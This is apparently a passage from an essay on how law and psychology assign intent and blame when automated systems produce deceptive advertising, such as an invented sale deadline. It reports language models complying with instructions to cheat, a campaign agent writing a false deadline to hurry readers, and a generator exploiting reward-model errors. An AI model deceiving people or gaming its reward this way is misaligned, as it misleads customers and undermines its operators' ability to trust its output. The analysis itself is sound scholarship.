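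Participants also read that the company paid its executives according to its profits. In the shoe experiment, the human in charge was one of those executives, so it was reasonable to distrust him. The AI received no bonus, but the executives' company had chosen it.

People think an AI can have bad motives. In a further experiment with 601 participants, some read that the person or AI in charge had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Among these participants, suspicion of the AI averaged 4.84, compared with 2.89 among those who read nothing about its past. Suspicion of a human with the same record was still higher, at 5.34.

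Earlier studies found that these beliefs affect how people respond to persuasion and to offers. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (Kim and Duhachek, 2020) found that an AI was more persuasive when it explained how to do something than why to do it, since people assume that it has no goals of its own. *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human!* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) found that people responded better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI, and to a generous one when it came from a person. A person can seem greedy for quoting a high price or kind for quoting a low one, while an AI seems neither.

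*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found something similar about hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, because they were less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

It is reasonable to think that a pricing algorithm isn't greedy, but greed may still have affected the price, because the firm may have set the algorithm to maximize revenue. A customer who looks for a motive only in the software will overlook the firm's motive.

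### Asking for profit without asking for lies

The bookshop owner set clicks as the goal and never asked for a false deadline. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can give an AI a goal without telling it to cheat. Participants saw the result of a die roll in private, reported a number and earned that many cents. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earns 60.

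The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them, and each instructed it in a different way. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for the bookshop.

| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants (95% range) | What the bookshop owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% (90–98%) | Write the advertisement |
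| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% (67–81%) | Dictate the wording |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train it | About 50% (43–60%) | Pick old advertisements for it to imitate |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% (8–19%) | Choose clicks from a menu |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

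Suppose someone rolls a two and would like six cents. If she reports the roll herself, she has to enter a six. If she writes rules for the machine, she has to tell it to report a six whenever the die shows a two. If she uses the dial, she only has to turn it towards profit, and the machine reports the false sixes. Köbis and colleagues argue that people often avoid profitable cheating because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them take the money without stating the lie.

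An advertiser who chooses clicks as the goal is in a similar position, since she gains from a false deadline even if she never thinks of one. But in the die task, the only way to earn more than an honest report would pay is to lie, so setting the dial to maximum profit comes close to asking for lies. An advertiser can get clicks honestly and may want only those. The experiment shows that setting a goal can let people benefit from cheating without asking for it, but it doesn't measure how many advertisers use goals this way.

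The explanation is also in some doubt. Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% even when people had to spell out every false report, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. They asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the claim that delegation makes cheating feel less bad is inferred from what people did. The dial may also exaggerate the effect. It had seven positions, and if every position short of full accuracy counts as cheating, a person who set it at random would be counted as honest only one time in seven.

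### Would a human have refused?

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as an advertiser might for a chatbot. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked humans for. A fourth study replaced the die with income that participants had to declare for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. In that study, participants asked machines for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

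The machines and the humans differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In the tax study, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

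A human assistant may therefore refuse an owner's order to put a false notice in the window. Giving the order to software removes that check, so false notices can become more common even if owners are no more dishonest than before.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings, and found that a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This is discouraging for platforms, because someone has to write a separate ban for each kind of dishonesty. The four models are several generations old, so their compliance rates may be a poor guide to how current agents behave. The results with the dial should stay relevant longer, since they depend on what people choose rather than on how a language model responds.

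People can also get dishonesty by choosing which agent works for them. In a supplementary study, participants looked at several agents' past reports and picked an agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An advertiser who picks whichever tool has brought in the most clicks may also be choosing a dishonest agent without knowing it.

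### Who gets the blame for the means?

A vague goal may also protect the person who sets it from other people's blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They then rated how much blame the user and the AI deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

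| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The second version is the closest to the bookshop case, and the user gets far less blame in it than in the first. Part of the reason must be that a user who only asks for money hasn't asked for anything wrong. No version of the story has the user make the same request of a human, so the drop doesn't show that the AI's choice took blame away from the user. More surprisingly, the last two rows are almost identical, so an AI that set its own goal got no more blame than one that only chose the means.

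In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two did the same thing. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. A bookshop owner might similarly look less responsible for text B once customers hear about the platform's part in it.

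How much people blame the AI also depends on what they are asked. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans first learned some basic ideas about legal fault. Each then divided the fault for two accidental harms, one involving a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and the other involving lost data, among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Only 36% gave the AI any fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI much more readily, but they were rating blame in general, and their AI had carried out a crime.

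Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI can't bear legal fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three parties. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. If people reacted to text B in the same way, some of the blame they first put on the software could end up with the owner, or with the customer who didn't ring the shop before setting out, and the platform would get less of it. But the range is very wide, and these participants answered an online survey alone, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

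### How wording changes the verdict

The owner could tell customers that "the AI decided to announce a last day", or that "we let software publish whatever got the most clicks". Both descriptions are fair, but the first directs attention to the software and the second to the shop.

Soh argues in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* that descriptions like the first have misled lawyers. Psychologists have long observed that people explain behaviour too much by character and too little by circumstances. If a man keeps a wallet he found, we call him dishonest before we ask whether he could have returned it. Soh thinks calling an AI system autonomous encourages the same habit, because it makes us look for character in the system and overlook the people who write and rewrite its program.

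Soh's example is the European Parliament. In a 2017 resolution that mentioned the Golem and Frankenstein's monster, the Parliament proposed giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In 2020 it called this status unnecessary, because what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Soh points out that the technology hadn't become any less sophisticated in those three years, but the Parliament had changed how it thought of AI.

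Soh argues from existing psychology and ran no new experiment, but the experiments on blame support part of the argument. They also suggest that firms can't count on avoiding blame by calling their AI autonomous. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, people blamed the user less when the AI chose the means. But Srinivasan and Abi found that people thought worse of a brand when its algorithm had a human name or learned from data. A company that gives its advertising agent a friendly name and calls it a self-learning colleague may find it harder to blame the agent later.

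Naming an algorithm Charles changed what people thought of the investment firm, even though the mistake and the losses were the same. If the name doesn't affect what the firm deserved, at least one group of participants must have misjudged the firm, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

Even if everyone agreed, they could be wrong. When the AI chose to hack, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated its ability to foresee the harm at 69 out of 100 and the user's at 42. That may be a fair reading of the story. People might also credit the bookshop optimiser with foresight, but it has only two click rates to go on and can't foresee anything about its readers. We have to test the system itself to find out what it foresaw. Whether the owner deserves blame depends on what she knew or could easily have found out, and we can't learn that by surveying her customers either.

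## How does the law find intent behind an automated advertisement?

The customer who made a wasted trip to the bookshop can often win a legal complaint without showing that anyone meant to mislead her. Most advertising law concerns an advertisement's effect on its readers, so a court doesn't have to decide what the system wanted or intended. Intent becomes relevant when someone alleges fraud or a regulator asks for a large penalty.

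### Rules that don't require intent

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement, the Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the advertiser intended to mislead anyone. Text B seems to meet both conditions, since a reasonable reader would believe a shop about its own sale, and a deadline is a good reason to go today. The customer can't sue under section 5 herself, but state consumer laws often allow private claims.

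Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law similarly bans business conduct that misleads people or is likely to, whatever the firm intended. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Federal Court ordered the travel site Trivago to pay $44.7 million for suggesting that it would help users find the cheapest hotel rates, when its algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click and often didn't highlight the cheapest rate. The court looked at the overall impression the site gave rather than at any single false statement.

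European law comes closest to describing text B. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". Those words refer to a purpose, so the bookshop owner could argue that nobody had one. But a regulator could still rely on the directive's general ban on misleading practices, which applies if a false claim is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

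The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a harmful effect can be enough without a harmful aim. But the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and they must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A wasted trip to a bookshop is probably not significant harm, so text B falls under ordinary advertising law.

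These rules apply most clearly to the owner, whose advertisement it is. Platforms have often been able to argue that they only pass on what advertisers write. In 2013 the High Court of Australia accepted this argument from Google, holding that Google hadn't itself misled anyone by displaying advertisers' misleading sponsored links. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims about content that other people provide. Both defences are harder to use for text B because the platform's own generator composed it. It isn't settled how far section 230 protects such text.

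### Can a firm say that the AI did it?

Air Canada tried something like this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but according to another page on the airline's website, the reduction wasn't available after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot.

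The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and because the claim required only carelessness, it doesn't show how to prove that a firm intended something. But it would still count against a bookshop owner who tried to blame the generator.

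California has a similar rule in a statute known as AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If text B led to a lawsuit there, neither the owner nor the platform could use that argument. They could still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable, or point to someone else's fault. If the customer accused the owner of fraud, the owner's best answer would be "I didn't know", which AB 316 doesn't rule out.

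HSF Kramer reports that in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), an Australian case about company directors, the Federal Court took the view that relying on AI to summarise information can't replace informed human judgment or excuse badly run decision-making. Directors therefore can't simply blame AI for their decisions, but a court may still have to decide what they knew.

### When a state of mind still matters

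Fraud is the clearest case. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. Honest carelessness isn't enough, so a bookshop owner who forgot to read her advertisements hasn't committed fraud. An owner who tells the system to write whatever gets clicks, and doesn't care whether it is true, comes much closer, even if she never sees text B.

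Knowledge also affects penalties. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from a firm that breaks one of its rules on deceptive practices only if the firm knew that its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) points out that regulators care at every stage, including when they decide whether to sue and whether to settle, if misconduct was deliberate, reckless or mistaken.

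Australian law also bans unconscionable conduct, which roughly means conduct far below accepted business standards. According to HSF Kramer, nobody has to prove that a firm intended harm, but what the firm knew about the risks can help show that its conduct was unconscionable.

Courts have usually looked for a firm's state of mind in a person, such as a director or a responsible manager. Bant and Faugno think this works for small companies but fails for large ones, where knowledge is spread across departments and the board can truthfully deny knowing what happened. Holding a firm liable for its employees' wrongs only partly solves the problem. It can make a well-run firm liable for one dishonest employee and let a badly run firm escape liability because no single employee did anything wrong. Automation makes it easier for a firm to escape this way, since there may have been no employee doing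 the job.

### The programmer's knowledge

A court can supply the missing state of mind by asking what the programmer knew. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The software based its prices on other people's orders. Boonen wanted it to keep running if those orders disappeared, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

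In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, and the usual orders stopped. B2C2's software then sold ether at about the fallback price in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't hold them to the trades. That defence depends partly on what the other side knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place. The majority therefore examined Boonen's state of mind. They relied on his software being deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected what he had programmed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to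 profit from such mistakes.

The evidence was that Boonen had wanted to protect his firm against unexpected events and hadn't thought such trades likely. The majority also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

On the majority's approach, a programmer has the necessary knowledge if he has the relevant type of mistake in mind and designs the program to exploit it. He doesn't have to foresee the particular mistake. An engineer who trained a generator to win clicks with invented deadlines would therefore have the necessary knowledge, even if he couldn't predict text B. The court would also consider what people learn while the software is running, for example from a customer's complaint.

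Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the majority had left out the most important evidence. When B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning, they realised at once that something had gone wrong and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have asked what an honest trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He said that parties who use computers to do their work haven't agreed to accept the results of every obvious malfunction.

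His test would work well for correcting text B. Anyone who saw the advertisement and knew when the sale ended would recognise the error immediately, so it wouldn't matter that no one knew both facts at the time. But Lord Mance was deciding whether to undo a trade, which can be fair even if neither side behaved badly. It would be much harsher to find the owner guilty of fraud because of what she would have known if she had looked.

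The majority's approach is harder to apply to systems that learn. The trial judge had suggested that the law might develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou (2025) argue that the ruling sidestepped this problem, and that the link between a programmer's intentions and a program's actions weakens as programs become more autonomous.

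"Deterministic" may not be the best word for the difference, because it also describes the bookshop optimiser, which always picks the text with more clicks. Even a language model can be deterministic in principle, if engineers fix the random numbers it uses to choose words. But the court also said that B2C2's software couldn't develop its own responses to varying conditions. Both descriptions fitted Boonen's program, whereas a trained generator can give the same output every time and still have learned a response that no engineer wrote. If we then ask the engineers what they had in mind, we learn why they wanted clicks, but very little about why the generator wrote "last day of the sale".

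Courts may also be wrong to look for intent in the programmer. Cheong and Zou report Harsimar Dhanoa's objection that courts should focus on the knowledge of the party that chooses and uses an algorithm, especially if it is a commonly available tool. The platform's engineers have never heard of the bookshop owner's sale, so it would be odd if her honesty depended on theirs.

### The firm's systems as its state of mind

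Under Bant's model of Systems Intentionality, described in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), a corporation's systems, policies and practices both reveal what it knows and intends and make up that knowledge and intent. The relevant system is the one the firm actually uses, which may differ from the one in its handbook.

She argues that a system exists for a purpose, so a firm that runs one intends at least the conduct that the system coordinates. Whether the firm also intends a particular result depends on details such as the default settings, the safeguards it leaves out, and what it does after something goes wrong. In her view, we can also presume that the firm knows the critical features of its system, since otherwise the system would work only by luck. A firm that claims there was an accident or a mistake has to prove it.

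Bant illustrates this with a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The cook may prove that it was a mistake, for instance by showing that the food processor broke down. But if the same thing happens repeatedly and the cook never changes the method, we should conclude that the cook means to make pancakes, whether a person or a machine beats the eggs.

The comparison draws on Mihailis Diamantis, who pointed out that people use recipes, maps and notes to help them think. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argued that a corporation's algorithms can likewise be part of its mind. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposed that a corporation should answer for an algorithm that it controls and benefits from, as it does for its employees. Both the bookshop and the platform have some control over the optimiser and benefit from its clicks, so this test could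 make the platform responsible, and the shop too if it is a corporation.

Bant argues that automated tools are a means by which a firm acts, not agents in their own right. According to Cheong and Zou, Bant and Jeannie Paterson warn that calling the tools agents could shield businesses from liability when the tools do something unexpected.

Two judges of the High Court of Australia used similar reasoning in *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a private college. The government lent students their fees, and those still enrolled on a certain date owed the money back with a 20% loan fee. According to the court's summary, the college knew it might enrol people who were unsuitable or didn't realise what they were signing up for, sometimes because its recruiting agents misbehaved. It had two controls that reduced this risk but removed them for about three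 months in late 2015.

Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice* says the college dropped its checks after recruiters complained about losing money, and its profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million. Many students ended up in debt for courses they never started. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* reports that the college argued it hadn't intended the recruiters to misbehave, but all the judges found its conduct unconscionable.

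Justices Michelle Gordon and James Edelman went further in separate opinions. They concluded from the college's system that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally, without having to find one guilty individual whose thoughts counted as the college's own. Gordon wrote that "corporations 'think' and act through systems".

The same reasoning could apply to an advertising platform. Suppose it checked every advertised deadline against the date the sale really ended, then dropped the check because honest advertisements got fewer clicks. It would be hard to believe the false deadlines that followed were an accident. In the bookshop case, however, there was no check to remove. Bant thinks a missing safeguard can also reveal a firm's intentions, but it is much better evidence if the firm knew about the problem and could easily have prevented it.

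It isn't clear how far other courts will follow this approach. The High Court of Australia lists "corporate systems liability" among the key terms on its page for *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the same case under its other name. Ben Chester Cheong says in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that two more judges supported Gordon's reasoning. Bant says only that this is arguable, and she describes the court's endorsement as partial and limited to the issues in the case. The Law Commission of England and Wales had earlier considered her model and did not recommend it to the government, though it thought the model might suit some specific offences.

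The judges also disagreed about what makes a system the firm's own. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon allowed that a system may grow out of everyday practice. This would matter for a generator that has learned to invent deadlines, because senior people may never have approved that practice. The court still looked at what individuals knew. It held an executive, Mr Wills, liable because he knew the essential facts and took part, and held the college's parent company liable by attributing his knowledge and conduct to it.

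The presumption that a firm knows the critical features of its system is weakest for software that learns. A cook who follows a cake recipe presumably knows that the cake contains flour, but a platform can run an ad generator profitably for months without knowing that it raises clicks partly by inventing deadlines. The generator's success then shows only that the platform wanted clicks.

Bant can reply that the platform's response to complaints will show whether it accepts the deadlines too. This seems right, but the best evidence then often comes only after people have been misled. The model is also little help when an owner runs the bookshop in her own name. She has a mind, so a court would use her conduct as evidence of what she actually thought.

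### Reasonable care instead of intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think courts should stop looking for intentions that AI systems don't have. They point out that the law already has two ways to decide cases without finding an actual intention. Courts can treat someone as having intended a result, as they do when a person acts knowing that harm is substantially certain. Or they can compare someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the person being judged was thinking.

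Ayres and Balkin propose two approaches for AI. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, courts would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI took reasonable care. Those people would bear the liability, since the program can't. Ayres and Balkin also think nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

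Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law asks what people were thinking. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Without this protection, people might keep quiet for fear of getting something wrong. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for requiring prosecutors in threat cases to prove something about the speaker's own state of mind. Ayres and Balkin say these reasons don't apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

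A language model might falsely accuse someone of crimes. One view is that we should compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because models don't investigate before they write. On this view, its makers should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output, fix new problems and warn users. A warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. Anyone who publishes what the model wrote should take reasonable steps to check it.

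In the bookshop case, a court following this approach would ask whether the platform tested for invented offers and whether the owner took reasonable steps to read what went out in her name. It wouldn't have to decide whether the optimiser had a concept of a false deadline. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a person who prompts an AI for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, should count as acting with actual malice, the knowledge or recklessness that defamation law requires. By the same reasoning, a court could treat an owner as reckless about text B, even if she never saw it, if she used automatic text to get deadlines whether or not they were true.

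But any liability would fall on the owner and the engineers, who, unlike the programs, have liberty to protect. Suppose one owner carelessly copies the wrong date into an advertisement by hand, and another carelessly lets software invent one. If courts replaced the knowledge requirement with a reasonable-care standard only in the second case, only the second owner could be liable for fraud, even though both were equally careless. Ayres and Balkin can fairly say that people who use risky tools should take precautions, which is a good reason to make the second owner pay for the harm but not to call her a fraudster.

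A standard of reasonable care also can't separate a platform that wanted false deadlines from one that overlooked them, unless the court goes on to ask what each of them knew. Bant and Faugno have a similar worry about offences of failing to prevent wrongdoing. They think these offences tend to settle at a low level of fault, close to negligence, even though a firm's lack of precautions may show what it values.

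### Treating the machine's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay agree with Ayres and Balkin that people should remain responsible, but they think it is a mistake to dismiss machine intent altogether. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not simply a report of what is in someone's mind. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case in which a man said he had only been joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Similarly, under American statutes on electronic contracts, software can form a binding contract without anyone reviewing it, because the decision to use the software for that purpose supplies the necessary intent.

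Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI systems. They treat as separate questions whether the law should attribute intent to a system's conduct for the purpose of a given rule, and how to manage the risks, for example through regulation or insurance. A court can decide the question of intent without making the system a legal person, and responsibility then falls on the principal, the person or company the system acts for.

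Five factors have been proposed for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional. The table applies them to the bookshop optimiser and to the campaign agent that planned its own tests and wrote "last day of the sale" to hurry people.

| Factor | Bookshop optimiser | Campaign agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Low, since it applies one rule to two texts | High, since it chose the themes and the wording |
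| Persistence towards a goal | Little, since it never has to overcome an obstacle | Considerable, since it replaced a rejected picture and kept to its plan |
| Design that leads people to rely on it | Some, because the advertisement appears in the shop's name | Some, for the same reason |
| Opacity | Low for the rule, high for the generator that wrote the text | High, though its notes may help |
| Setting in which people use it | Low risk for a bookshop | Low risk for a shop, higher if it sold loans to vulnerable people |

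The case for treating the campaign agent's deception as intentional is clearly stronger. This fits the earlier tests of intention, but Gervais and Nay don't need to settle whether the agent really had an intention. They also let the answer depend on the legal rule, so a court might treat the agent's conduct as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

Their factors seem to mix evidence of intent with reasons to hold a firm responsible. Initiative and persistence are evidence that a system acted for a purpose. Opacity and a risky setting are not evidence of purpose, though they may be good reasons to make a firm explain itself or pay. If a platform can't explain why its generator wrote text B, a court might reasonably assume that the platform tested the generator poorly. But it would be strange to conclude that the generator is more likely to have deceived people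 on purpose because nobody understands it.

Gervais and Nay could reply that this objection relies on an idea of intent they reject, since they use "intent" for a decision about responsibility. But then it isn't clear what the word adds. A court can hold a platform liable in negligence for a risky design without calling the generator's conduct intentional.

Attribution is also more awkward for fraud than for contracts. Someone who sets up software to make contracts has agreed to be bound by them, but the bookshop owner hasn't agreed to deceive anyone. If the campaign agent intended to mislead readers and the law treated that intention as hers, she would have committed fraud without being dishonest herself. Gervais and Nay's flexible approach lets a court avoid this result by refusing to attribute the intention to her, but the court would still have to look for knowledge or recklessness on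 her part.

Their approach also needs a principal. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that older nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position. This is less of a problem in advertising, because someone opened the account and pays the bills. It is harder to divide responsibility between the owner and the platform. Gervais and Nay would divide it by role, since developers shape how a system behaves and the firms that deploy it choose the setting and the safeguards. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which of them, if either, should count as having intended text B.

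### Deception that nobody planned

Lauren Willis, in *Deception by Design* (2020), argues that online marketing can deceive people without anyone at the firm planning it. Software that tries many designs and keeps whatever sells will tend to arrive at deceptive designs if they sell. The bookshop optimiser did this with only two texts to choose from.

She is also concerned with how anyone would prove it. A regulator could once bring a printed advertisement to court and ask how a reasonable reader would understand it. Online, different people may see different versions, and the software may replace them every few hours. Text B appeared 90,000 times, so someone could easily have kept a copy, but a more personalised system might have shown 900 versions 100 times each. There may also be no memo proposing a false deadline, because no employee had to propose one.

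Willis proposes requiring fair marketing by design. Firms that use design and testing to sell would also have to use them to avoid deceiving people, and their success would depend on what customers actually understood. This makes sense for automated advertising because the platform already runs experiments and would only have to measure customers' understanding as well as clicks.

Suppose the platform shows each of the bookshop's texts to 400 people and asks them when the sale ends. Of those who read text A, 20 (5%) wrongly think it ends today, compared with 280 (70%) of those who read text B. That difference is far too large to put down to chance. A rule that blocked any text misleading more than 10% of readers would stop text B before it got its 80,000 further views, whatever its click-through rate.

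The date check suggested earlier would be a cheaper way than the survey to catch a plainly false date. The survey is more useful for texts that mislead without saying anything false. "Don't miss out: the sale is on today" is true throughout the sale, but many readers may take it to mean that today is the last day. A survey would show that misunderstanding, which a date check would miss because the text gives no closing date.

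Surveying 400 people about every text would cost more than many small shops spend on advertising, so the platform would probably have to test common phrases and apply the results to many advertisers. Some people will misread even a careful advertisement, and a regulator would have to decide how many is too many. A generator trained to pass the survey might learn to write advertisements that draw the right answers without being any clearer, much as AdLlama's training exploited errors in its reward model.

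But testing would make the platform's state of mind much easier to prove. A platform that has seen the 70% figure and runs text B anyway knows that it is misleading people, and a court can conclude this without finding an intention in the software. Without a duty to test, a platform has a reason not to run tests, because the results could be used against it.
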